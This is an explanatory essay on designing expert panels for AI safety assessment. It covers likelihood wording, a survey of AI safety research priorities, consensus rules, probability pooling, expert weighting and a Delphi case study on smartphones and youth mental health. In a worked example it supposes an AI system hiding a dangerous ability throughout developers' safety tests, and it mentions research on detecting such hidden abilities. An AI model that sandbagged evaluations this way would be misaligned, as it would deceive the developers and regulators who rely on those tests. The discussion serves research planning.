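| Term | IPCC definition | Median without numbers in the sentence | Median with numbers |
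|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. When participants read that the Northern Hemisphere was "very likely" warmer in the second half of the twentieth century than in any other 50-year period of the last 500 years, a quarter of them thought this meant a probability below 70%.

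The table of definitions helped only a little. It raised the share of participants' ranges that lay wholly within the IPCC's definition from 6.1% to 13.5%, excluding those for "more likely than not", which wasn't on the official scale. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Narrower ranges worked better still. Among readers who saw them, 39% of the ranges they gave agreed with the IPCC's, compared with 22% among readers who saw the wide ones.

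The wording of some sentences may exaggerate the confusion about the negative terms. To get enough sentences with "unlikely" and "very unlikely", Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the originals, mostly as double negatives. One became a statement that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Someone who lost track of the negatives would have entered a high number for a low-probability term. That can't explain the results for "very likely", because those sentences weren't rewritten.

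*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) had the same outcome with a much larger study, covering nearly 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, 27% of participants who had only the table of definitions understood the IPCC's meaning, compared with 40% of those who saw the numbers beside the words. Budescu told the reporters that people may have let their own opinion of the event influence their answer.

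Budescu recommends that the IPCC always print numbers with the words, let authors narrow the range when they know more, and move the boundaries to match ordinary usage. When his group redefined four terms to match usage in American data, British and Australian participants' answers agreed with the new definitions about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the official ones. Part of that gain is automatic, because the group had found the official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" much too narrow, and a wider range will contain more answers even if nobody understands the term better.

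An AI safety panel needs likelihood terms less than the IPCC does, because its members enter numbers. If the median probability is 15% and the middle half of the answers runs from 5% to 40%, the report can print those figures. Confidence is harder to report, because "medium confidence" doesn't correspond to a number that a reader could check. The panel could print a short description of the evidence next to the rating, for example "confidence 4 out of 9: two laboratory studies, both on older models".

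### The survey of AI safety research areas

The closest AI safety has come to rating two qualities separately is a survey of research priorities from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked researchers to rate the *importance* and *tractability* of the areas they knew from 1 to 5. For importance, researchers rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

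Neither scale measures confidence in a finding, so the survey is a precedent only for the two-rating format. It still shows what happens when organisers combine the two ratings.

O'Brien and colleagues scored each area's "promise" out of 25 by multiplying its average importance by its average tractability. Research on predicting which new abilities appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second at 20.22, followed by tests for deception and related behaviour at 20.19. Theoretical work on how neural networks learn came last. Six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities.

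Further down, the product ranks very different areas together. Access control (limiting who can use or tamper with a model) scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Building AI systems whose safety people can verify scored 3.92 and 3.33. Both products come to 13.06, so a funder who saw only that number would treat the two areas alike. The four people who rated access control thought it mattered a great deal but that $10 million wouldn't accomplish much. The 12 who rated verifiable systems disagreed more than the raters of any other area.

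A funder can do better with the separate ratings. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, the institute's short summary, lists access control, supply chain security and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as important areas that need more time and money. A government could take these on, since it can spend more than $10 million and wait longer than two years.

O'Brien and colleagues describe their 15 most promising areas as those that averaged at least 4 on both scales. Exactly 15 areas in their full results meet that condition, but the published list contains the 15 areas with the highest product of the two scores. It therefore includes two areas with tractability below 4 and omits two that qualify.

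Only 53 of the 515 researchers the team invited (about 10%) rated at least one area. Because people rated only what they knew, some averages rest on very few answers. The top area's perfect 5 for importance came from three people. If a fourth had given it a 3, its average would have fallen to 4.5 and its product to 19.13, and it would have dropped from first place to joint fourth. Another 29 areas, including everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, had too few ratings to rank.

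O'Brien and colleagues recruited largely by inviting people who had written key papers in each area, so many respondents were probably rating their own line of work. The survey was anonymous, so the team couldn't check whether this raised the scores. This recruitment method also makes it less surprising that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which is one of the headline results. The team asks readers to treat the results as directional and notes that the field had already moved on by the time of publication.

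### Two findings with nearly the same product

Suppose a panel rates the following findings from 1 to 9 for confidence and for importance.

- *Finding A.* "Small changes in the wording of a test question can change a language model's score." Confidence 8, importance 3.
- *Finding B.* "An AI system could hide a dangerous ability throughout a developer's safety tests." Confidence 3, importance 9.

A's product is 24 and B's is 27, so a ranking by product would put B just ahead of A. That order depends on how the organisers number the scale. If confidence ran from 0 to 8 instead of 1 to 9, the same judgements would give products of 21 for A and 18 for B.

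The panel can state finding A as established and do nothing more with it, since few people would pay for another study of it. It should publish finding B as an open question, explain why the evidence is weak, and name the experiment most likely to settle it.

To illustrate the difference with rough numbers, suppose the panel puts the probability of B at 30%. If B is true, being unprepared would cost society 100 units, and extra precautions that prevent this loss cost 20. Without further research, the precautions are the better choice, because 20 is less than the expected loss of 30. A study that settled whether B is true would let developers pay for the precautions only if they were needed. This would lower the expected cost from 20 to 6, so the study is worth up to 14. For A, suppose the probability is 95%, the possible loss is 5, and the remedy, running each test with several wordings,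 costs 1. A study that settled A would be worth at most 0.05, because there is only a 5% chance that the remedy is unnecessary.

The calculation uses a probability, and a confidence rating of 3 is not a probability of 30%. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence that way. A panel that wants to reason like this needs to ask for the probability as well. The example also shows that low confidence isn't a reason to do nothing, because the precautions were already worth taking at 30%.

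Whether B deserves research money also depends on whether research could change the rating, which is what O'Brien and colleagues meant by tractability. Their respondents were hopeful in this case. Detecting hidden abilities received 16 ratings, more than any other area, and averaged 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. The raters also disagreed less about it than about any other area.

Members may also give a confidence rating of 3 either because there is hardly any evidence or because there is good evidence that the claim is false. Only the first calls for research. The organisers can tell the two apart by asking the panel to rate the opposite claim too, in this case that no AI system could pass the tests while hiding a dangerous ability. If both claims get a 3, the panel doesn't know which is true. If the opposite claim gets an 8, the panel has rejected B.

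### How the ratings can go wrong

Importance ratings depend on the rater's values, but confidence ratings shouldn't. An expert whose main fear is human extinction might give B a 9, while one who cares most about unfair treatment of loan applicants might give it a 5, even if they agree on all the facts. O'Brien and colleagues' definition of importance also reflects values through its thresholds for deaths and money. Privacy research would have been unlikely to score well even if enough people had rated it, since privacy violations seldom kill anyone.

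Organisers can't remove this dependence, but they can narrow the question. They can ask "How much should this finding, if true, change the tests a developer runs before releasing a model?" instead of "How important is this finding?" The narrower question is easier to answer, and readers can see what the answer refers to. Organisers can also ask people who aren't technical experts, since an expert on deception in language models has no special authority on how much society should care about it. GRADE panels often include patients for this reason, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest workshops or surveys to bring in the wider public. Experts would still have to explain a finding's consequences so that outsiders could judge its importance.

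Each rating can also influence the other. *Lost in Translation?* cites research which found that people take a probability term to mean a higher number when it describes a severe outcome than when it describes a neutral one. A panel member who has just rated a claim 9 for importance may likewise find weak evidence for it more persuasive. But a cautious scientist might demand more proof because a false alarm would do so much harm. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to be aware that they can word a finding to avoid false alarms or to avoid missed dangers. If panel members differ in which error they try to avoid, their confidence ratings will differ even when they read the evidence identically.

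The influence could also run the other way. A member who thinks B is nonsense may give it a low importance score, even though the question was how much would follow *if* it were true.

Organisers can guard against this by collecting the two ratings on different days and starting every importance question with "Assume that this claim is true." They can also measure the problem by having a random half of the panel rate importance first and the other half rate confidence first. A difference in average confidence between the halves would suggest that thinking about the stakes had changed how members judged the evidence. Checking whether important claims get higher confidence ratings would be less informative, because important questions may attract more research and so have better evidence.

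### Confidence levels in the two international AI reports

In setting out its role, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comments on the strength of evidence for whole classes of risk. It calls the evidence base uneven, and gives harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as examples of risks that now have robust empirical evidence. Where uncertainty is high, it identifies gaps for researchers to fill. "Robust" is also the top grade on the IPCC's evidence scale, but here it describes a subject rather than a finding. Even if the evidence on a subject is robust overall, some claims about it may rest on a single study while others rest on twenty.

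The executive summary of the United Nations panel's report attaches no confidence levels or likelihood terms to its findings. It uses ordinary hedges instead, sometimes the same word with different meanings. It says that AI-assisted screening of scientific literature "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some settings, and that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The first "may" expresses doubt about a measurement of something that has already happened. The second concerns a future event, and a panel member who thought its probability was 1% could accept the sentence as readily as one who thought it was 60%.

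Other findings have no hedge, such as the statement that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. IPCC authors may also drop the qualifier when the evidence is overwhelming, but their readers can compare the sentence with others that carry a label. The UN panel's summary has no labels, so a reader can't tell whether the panel considered the evidence overwhelming or never rated it.

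If each of the 40 members rated 100 findings for confidence and importance, the 200 ratings would take each member less than two hours at 30 seconds per rating, on top of the time needed to read the evidence. A government reading an entry such as "confidence 4 (middle half of ratings 2 to 7), importance 8 (7 to 9)" could see that the members agreed the question was important but disagreed about the answer.

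## Combining the ratings and reporting dissent

After the last round, the organisers have to turn the ratings into a finding, and whether the panel counts as having agreed can depend on the rule they use. Suppose 20 experts have rated the claim that mid-2025 language models make novices more likely to complete a typical laboratory task. Eight gave it 8 out of 9, four gave it 7, one gave it 5 and seven gave it 2. Researchers have used each of the following rules or a close variant.

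| Rule | This panel | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median of at least 7 | Median 7 | Consensus |
| At least 75% of ratings are 7 or more | 60% | No consensus |
| At least 70% are 7 or more, and no more than 15% are 3 or less | 60% and 35% | No consensus |
| Median of at least 6, with an interquartile range of 2 or less | Median 7, range 6 | No consensus |
| Disagreement if at least a third rate the claim 1 to 3 and at least a third rate it 7 to 9 | 35% and 60% | Disagreement |

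The last rule adapts the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which doctors use to judge which patients should have a given procedure. In its classic form, nine doctors rate each case, and they count as disagreeing if at least three choose 1 to 3 and at least three choose 7 to 9.

The median rule is the least useful to readers here, because the median would still be 7 if all eight people below it had rated the claim 1. Under the percentage rule, the claim correctly fails to reach consensus, but it would also fail if all 20 experts had rated it 5, so the rule doesn't distinguish a divided panel like this one from an undecided one. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* distinguishes agreement with the statement from agreement among the members. A panel that unanimously rates a claim 2 has reached consensus only in the second sense, and organisers should publish that as a finding too.

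### Thresholds in practice

*Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of the 98 that claimed to assess consensus, only 72 defined it. The most common definition was the percentage of members who agree, and the median threshold was 75%. Consensus was reported in 86 of the studies, but only 42 had set a threshold in advance. Practice still varies. Among the newer health studies that Schifano and Niederberger examined, 81% used percentage agreement, and *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* mentions a review that found cut-offs from 20% to 100%.

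The choice of consensus rule greatly affects how many items pass. In *How to reach agreement*, Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023) applied nine published rules to the same final ratings from two projects on which outcomes medical trials should measure. In the project on newborn babies in general, the strictest rule passed five of the 114 outcomes and the loosest passed 44. In the other, on a birth defect of the abdominal wall, the totals ranged from seven to 39 out of 87. It made little difference whether they ranked the outcomes by mean, by median or by the share of high scores.

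Webbe and colleagues also checked how well each rule picked out the outcomes that a later meeting chose for the final list. No rule was perfect, and the best rule differed between the two projects. The test also favored the rules, because the results of the Delphi rounds shaped what the meeting discussed. Nobody has an independent list of the outcomes that deserve consensus, so a threshold of 75% is a convention, with no evidence that agreement becomes reliable at that level.

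Some measures of consensus also depend on features of the panel unrelated to the claim. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) simulated three-round Delphi studies and tested nine such measures. Most were sensitive to how readily members conform to the group. The interquartile range was less sensitive to conformity but the most sensitive to panel size.

The threshold can influence the ratings. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which members were more likely to move towards the group's view when they learned that agreement was above 75%. Telling members the percentage therefore helps claims that narrowly passed one round to pass by a wider margin in the next.

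Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, warn that researchers can search their data for consensus and report it selectively. Preregistration prevents this, but the registered consensus rule may still be the wrong one. If organisers publish how many members gave each rating, readers can apply a different rule and see whether the verdict changes.

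### Pooling probabilities

When members give probabilities instead of ratings, organisers often combine them into a single figure. Suppose ten experts put the chance of a particular disaster at 0.1% and ten put it at 25%. The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is 12.6%.

The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, which for a yes-or-no question is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The geometric mean is

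√(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 1/55,

or a probability of about 1.8%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this as taking the ordinary average of the experts' log-odds, the logarithms of their odds. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the linear and logarithmic pools as by far the most studied methods.

Suppose ten experts put the probability of a disaster at 0.1% and ten put it at 25%. Averaging their probabilities gives 12.6%, while averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 1.8%. Nobody on the panel believes either figure, yet the two can lead to opposite decisions. If the disaster would cost 100 units and a precaution that prevents it costs 5, the precaution is worth taking at 12.6% but not at 1.8%. Using the median doesn't solve this, because it is also 12.6% when the panel is evenly split and jumps to 0.1% or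 25% if one expert changes their estimate to the other group's.

The best argument for the arithmetic mean assumes that one of the experts has the right model of the problem and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, points out that averaging the probabilities is right in that case. For example, if one camp says 0.1%, the other says 25%, and each is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is about 12.6% of the loss at stake. Even if the first camp lowered its estimate to zero, the expected loss would still be 12.5%.

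Defenders of the geometric mean reply that very low probabilities may contain information that the arithmetic mean discards. If the ten sceptics had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would hardly have moved, but the geometric pool would have fallen tenfold, to about 0.18%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the sceptics have good reasons for the lower figure, but a serious weakness if they don't. A single expert who answers zero reduces the geometric pool to zero, whatever the other 19 think. In the 272-expert study, a geometric pool would have been zero if anyone had put no points on catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues reported arithmetic means.

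A reader of the essay offers a counterexample about a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader answers with a case in which the numbers are the same but the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. No formula can distinguish the two cases from the numbers alone, so organisers need to look at the reasons behind the estimates before pooling them.

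The probability that the geometric pool gives one outcome can also depend on how the organisers divide up the others. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one expert gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric pool is 75%, 15% and 10%. If the organisers merge the last two outcomes before pooling, the first outcome's probability drops to 68%, though neither expert has changed their mind about it. The arithmetic mean gives the first outcome 67.5% either way. With the geometric pool, the probability of catastrophe could therefore depend on how many milder levels of harm the organisers put on the scale.

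On single yes-or-no questions, the geometric pool has a better record. Commenters on the essay report that averaging log-odds or taking the median beats averaging probabilities on the forecasting platform Metaculus. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) also reports that the geometric pool guarantees the largest improvement over trusting an expert picked at random, provided forecasts are scored with the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident errors heavily. But forecasters on such platforms answer many questions that soon resolve, and they learn from the results. Experts on rare disasters don't get this practice, so there is less reason to think their extreme answers are informative.

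#### When the answer lies outside the range

Both pools give a figure between the experts' answers, but the right figure is sometimes outside that range. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two experts with separate evidence each lower their estimate to 25%. Each expert's evidence favors "no" by 3 to 1, so their combined evidence favors it by 9 to 1, and the probability should be 10%. If they had started at 10% and each had risen to 25%, their combined evidence would justify 50%.

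Extremizing means moving a pooled probability further from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites earlier work showing that a simple average of forecasts tends not to be extreme enough. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that, when forecasters have different information, slight extremizing is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to make it worse. That result applies to a pooling method closely related to the logarithmic pool.

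An AI safety panel should be wary of extremizing. Its members mostly read the same few experiments, so extremizing would count that evidence several times. The effect can also be large. Squaring the odds, one simple way to extremize, would lower the 12.6% average to 2.0%, and the ten experts who said 25% would have good reason to object.

For a panel as divided as this one, organisers should publish the two groups of answers as the main result. If a government needs one number for a cost-benefit calculation, the arithmetic mean is usually safer because it gives weight to the possibility that the worried group is right. Organisers should name the formula in the preregistered plan, and they can report the other pooled estimate beside the chosen one. A sevenfold gap between the two estimates, as in this example, suggests that the panel has no shared view to summarise.

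### Weighting experts by their record

The methods above count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Besides the real questions, the experts answer test questions, often about ten, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each one, they give a median estimate and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

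The organisers then score each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is roughly the probability that an expert whose ranges deserved 90% confidence would, by chance, do as badly as this expert did. If only four of an expert's ten ranges contain the true value, that probability is about 1 in 7,000. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their accuracy is below a set minimum. The organisers use these weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

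Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and used the rest to compare the weighted average with an equal-weight one. The weighted average did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, and it was less statistically accurate than the equal-weight average. Some users, such as someone building a sea wall, might prefer a wider range that is more likely to contain the truth.

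Robert Clemen had earlier questioned the method in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He left out one test question at a time, predicted it using weights based on the rest, and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this check is unfair to his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the result is then judged on that same question. The objection is reasonable, but both sides were judging the method by its test questions, since the answers to the real ones are rarely available.

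That gap matters more in AI safety, where the test questions may have little in common with the real ones. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected before the laboratory trial could supply a few relevant test questions, but someone who predicted that trial well might still be a poor judge of whether novices will cause an epidemic. The weights can also be concentrated on a few people. Organisers who recruited both camps might find that one camp receives little or no weight because of its answers to ten questions on a different subject.

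A sensible compromise is to run the test questions, publish the scores, and report the weighted and unweighted results together. Even organisers who reject the weights would learn whether their experts' ranges are usually too narrow.

### Accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion

Combining ratings claim by claim can also produce a report that contradicts itself. Suppose three experts consider two premises about 2028. The first is that a widely available language model will be able to teach a novice every step of a hazardous laboratory procedure. The second is that the safeguards on such models will fail against a determined novice. The conclusion is that a determined novice will be able to learn the procedure from a model, which is true only if both premises are true.

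| | Models can teach it | Safeguards will fail | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method that combines yes-or-no judgements one claim at a time can always give a consistent result and also meet a few modest conditions, such as treating all group members alike.

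A higher threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose 15 members of a 20-person panel accept each of two premises, which meets a 75% threshold, and no one rejects both. Only ten members then accept both premises and therefore the conclusion. With a third premise and five more dissenters, only five would accept it. The report would then present three consensus findings, even though three-quarters of the panel rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

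Organisers can prevent this by having members rate the conclusion separately and publishing how many accept each combination of premises. If members accept the premises but reject the conclusion, the organisers have to say which result readers should use. The premise ratings deserve more trust when the premises need different expertise. For example, virologists know more about what a novice has to learn and security researchers know more about safeguards, so the best estimate may come from asking each group about its own premise. But the organisers would then be drawing the conclusion themselves and should label it as their own inference.

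Combining probabilities raises a similar difficulty. Suppose an attack has two steps, which two experts treat as independent. One expert gives each step a 20% chance of success, and the other gives each a 60% chance. Averaging their estimates for each step gives 40%, and so 16% for the attack. Multiplying each expert's own estimates first gives 4% and 36%, which average to 20%. The second calculation is better because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is usually pessimistic about the next, and averaging step by step discards that pattern.

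### Publishing disagreement

Many Delphi studies drop claims that don't reach consensus. For example, *A study protocol for international consensus guidelines on music therapy* calls for discarding any statement with less than 60% agreement. This is reasonable for a treatment guideline, which has to tell therapists what to do. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* required at least 85% agreement but kept the statements that fell short and reported them as areas of divergence. An AI safety panel should also keep and report the claims that don't reach consensus.

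The simplest way to report dissent is to print how many members chose each rating. For the claim at the start of this section, the counts are seven 2s, one 5, four 7s and eight 8s. Outsiders can use such data to question the procedure. A reviewer of the multi-analyst guidance by Aczel and colleagues noticed that two items had each received a rating of 1, the strongest disagreement, and asked why the preregistered rule had no minimum. A minimum would have let one person veto an item that nearly everyone else supported, so it would be fairer to let the item pass and publish the objection.

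Labels can help readers who won't study the numbers. A rating scheme published by Penn Medicine has a separate category, "May Be Appropriate (with Disagreement)", for medical procedures on which most committee members' ratings differ from the median. The committee reports a score of 5 for these procedures. The label is more useful than the score, which may not match any member's view. Speed and Metwally also consider the experts' reasons. For instance, they recognise "operational consensus" when 67% to 74% of a panel leans the same way and the others have only minor reservations. The 60% in the example would count as divergent unless the two sides' reasons were compatible.

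A minority statement explains why some members reject a finding. For the laboratory claim, it might read:

> Seven of the 20 members rejected this finding. They gave most weight to the trial's main measure, on which the language-model group did no better. Five of them would accept the claim if a trial with at least 500 novices found a higher completion rate.

A dissenting statement needs to begin with the number of people who support it, because a well-written statement from one person can look as weighty as a finding that 19 others accept. Companies or campaigners might also quote the dissent as proof that the science is unsettled. That is a real drawback, but hiding dissent, as the radiation geneticists did in 1956, misleads readers more than publishing it does.

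Organisers should specify in the preregistered plan who may write a minority statement, how long it can be and whether the majority may reply. People who reject a finding for different reasons should be able to write separate statements, because a joint text would falsely imply that they share the same reasons. Organisers also have to reconcile these statements with Delphi's anonymity, which protects dissenters but makes it harder for readers to check for conflicts of interest. They could make signing optional and publish each unsigned author's type of employer.

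When a claim splits the panel about evenly, neither side is clearly a minority, so the organisers can publish a named disagreement. This entry gives the dispute a title, describes each position and its support, and identifies the crux. The laboratory claim might appear under the title "Do gains on single steps predict success at the whole task?" A funder could use that question as the starting point for a study, whereas "no consensus" would not identify what to study.

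### Ice sheets in the IPCC's 2007 report

The best-known complaint about how a consensus report handled an extreme possibility concerns the IPCC's sea-level projections. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres between 1990 and 2100. Its 2007 report projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, so a hasty reader could have concluded that the worst case had become less severe.

The 2007 range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Some glaciers had recently sped up in ways that existing models could not reproduce. The authors assumed that the ice would keep flowing at the rate of 1993 to 2003. They noted that the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow increased in step with temperature, but said they could not exclude larger values and did not know enough to give an upper bound.

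*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer and three colleagues, 2007) criticised this approach, arguing that the pursuit of consensus can lead a panel to leave out or play down extreme outcomes, which policymakers also need to understand. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) proposed more generally that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and they fear losing credibility if they sound alarmist.

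The IPCC did disclose the omission, and it had little evidence on which to base a number. Later research partly supports that caution. In 2016 DeConto and Pollard published a model in which Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100, but subsequent analyses of the same process produced much lower estimates. The IPCC has also erred in the other direction. Another part of the 2007 assessment wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

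These replies justify the authors' refusal to invent an upper bound, but not their choice of headline. The headline range was precise but excluded the largest uncertainty, and newspapers and planners could easily repeat it without that caveat. A panel of the kind described here could have published a range for the processes that models captured and a separate, low-confidence finding on the ice sheets, showing how widely the experts' estimates differed.

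Bamber and colleagues (2019) weighted estimates from 22 ice-sheet experts using Cooke's method. For a world about 5°C warmer, they calculated a 5% chance that sea level would rise by more than two metres by 2100. The IPCC drew on that study in its 2021 report. For the highest-emissions scenario, it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres and stated separately, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. Reporting both lets a town planning a beach promenade work from the likely range and the designers of a nuclear power station prepare for two metres.

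## A test case: smartphones and adolescent mental health

Psychologists have argued for years about whether smartphones and social media harm teenagers' mental health. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that they do, by reducing teenagers' sleep, attention and time with friends and by causing addiction. Other researchers, including Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, think the effects are small or the evidence is inconclusive. Meanwhile, governments are considering or adopting school phone bans and higher age limits for social media.

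In May 2025 a team led by Valerio Capraro and Jay Van Bavel published *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media*, a Delphi study of the dispute in which they put 26 claims to more than 120 researchers. It is the closest recent case of a structured consensus procedure applied to a scientific question that had publicly split a field.

### How the study worked

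A core group of four researchers took the claims from Haidt's book because it contained many testable statements and policy proposals that governments were already considering. Seven claims were about trends, such as a decline in teenagers' mental health. Eight were about how heavy phone use could lead to poor mental health, six were about girls, and five were about policy.

Ten people worked on the claims, including Haidt, his chief researcher Zach Rausch, and Jean Twenge, who has also argued that phones do harm. None of the sceptics cited in the paper's introduction was among them. To keep the study neutral, Haidt and Rausch did not analyse the data or write the first draft, and Capraro, who had never published on the subject, led the summary of the evidence. These precautions protected the analysis but did not extend to the choice of questions, and the panel rated no claims about the benefits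 of social media or about other causes of distress, such as abusive parents. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge both omissions.

The organisers invited 229 experts by name, advertised on academic forums and asked early respondents to suggest others. They let nominators decide who counted as an expert. In the first survey, 150 people gave their overall view of smartphones and social media. Two-thirds said the effect depended on context, 26% called it negative and 4% called it positive. These figures may reflect opinion in the field, or people who were worried may have been keener to take part.

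In the first survey, experts then said whether each claim was probably true or probably false, which way the evidence pointed, what kind of evidence existed, and which studies they would cite. For all 26 claims, more experts chose "probably true" than "probably false".

Capraro used the answers to write a summary, several paragraphs long, of the evidence on each claim, and a review team checked his drafts. In three further surveys, the panel rated how accurately each summary described the state of knowledge. After each of the first two surveys, Capraro revised the text or answered the objections, and he invited some critics to join the review team. Work on a summary would stop once everyone rated it "accurate" or "somewhat accurate", or after the third round.

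Only one summary reached 100%, on the claim that chronic lack of sleep can harm mental health. The others reached between 92.2% and 99.2%, and the abstract gives 92% to 97% for the headline conclusions. These figures exclude people who answered "I don't know".

The preprint mentions no preregistration. The organisers took their stopping rule and their measure of agreement from earlier Delphi studies, and they posted data, drafts and replies to critics online, so outsiders can retrace most of what they did. But without a dated plan, outsiders can't confirm that the organisers set the rules before seeing any ratings.

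#### What the authors vouched for

The paper has 120 authors, most of whom contributed only by answering at least one survey. Experts who didn't want their names on it could answer anonymously. A note on contributions lists who designed the study, who helped review the summaries and who only answered surveys, but not which of the 26 summaries each author accepts.

The summary on addiction shows why that matters. Two comments in the last survey disputed the summary's statement that no expert had provided experimental evidence, and cited a randomised experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. Gentzkow and Song also co-wrote the consensus paper. The organisers had already said they would make no more revisions, so they printed the objections next to the summary's conclusion.

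The authors also declared their interests. Van Bavel and Steve Rathje, another core group member, had worked for the state of New Mexico on a case related to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Van Bavel had also received funding from a Google unit, and a third core member, Laura Globig, had a Google grant. Readers could suspect bias in either direction, but the disclosure lets them take these ties into account.

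### Agreement that the evidence is unclear

The high percentages measure agreement with the summaries, and a summary can be much weaker than the claim it discusses.

| Original claim | Beliefs in the first survey | Conclusion of the final summary | Rated accurate or somewhat accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use can cause social deprivation | Two-thirds probably true, 17% probably false | The strength and even the direction of any effect probably depend on individual and social factors | 96.7% |
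| Heavy use can cause behavioural addiction | Majority probably true | There is some preliminary correlational evidence and almost no experimental evidence | 92.2% |
| A minimum age of 16 for social media would benefit teenagers | More than 56% probably true, less than 21% probably false | The evidence is insufficient to support or challenge the claim | 93.7% |
| Teenagers' mental health has declined in the Nordic countries | 52% didn't know | There is some evidence of a decline in some of these countries | 97.9% |

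Campaigners for and against a minimum age could both accept the summary in the third row, so the 93.7% does not measure how many experts expect the policy to work. Some panel members confused rating the summary with rating the claim, and the organisers had to remind them of the difference after the second survey.

The stopping rule made the summaries more cautious. Haidt and Rausch explain in *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, a post on their newsletter After Babel, that a few objectors could force a revision because the goal was unanimity. Earlier Delphi researchers called this rewording problem forced consensus, but here the organisers kept the original claims and published the first ratings of them. The only causal claim about harm to teenagers that the panel firmly endorsed was that heavy phone use can cause "some sleep problems".

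The Nordic figure has another weakness. Half the panel initially said they didn't know, yet 95 of the 97 people who rated the summary in the last survey accepted it. Many of them had probably learned about the Nordic evidence from the summary itself, so they could judge whether it was well argued but not whether it left out important studies.

### What the public heard

In *The science of smartphones*, the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang quotes Van Bavel as saying, "There's a consensus building around these devices and our mental health." That is defensible for sleep, but many listeners would take it to mean that experts agree phones cause depression. The Ringer's *What experts really think about smartphones and mental health* (2025), which introduced an interview with Van Bavel, described the study as asking experts whether claims were probably true, probably false or unknown,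 but this was only the first survey. The think tank AEI presented the study as the kind of evidence that could support policymakers who want regulation, although the panel had found the evidence on all three proposed policies inconclusive.

Capraro was more careful. According to a comment on After Babel, when someone asked him whether all these academics say smartphones harm young people, he replied that this was "not accurate" and that the study had found causal evidence only for sleep problems.

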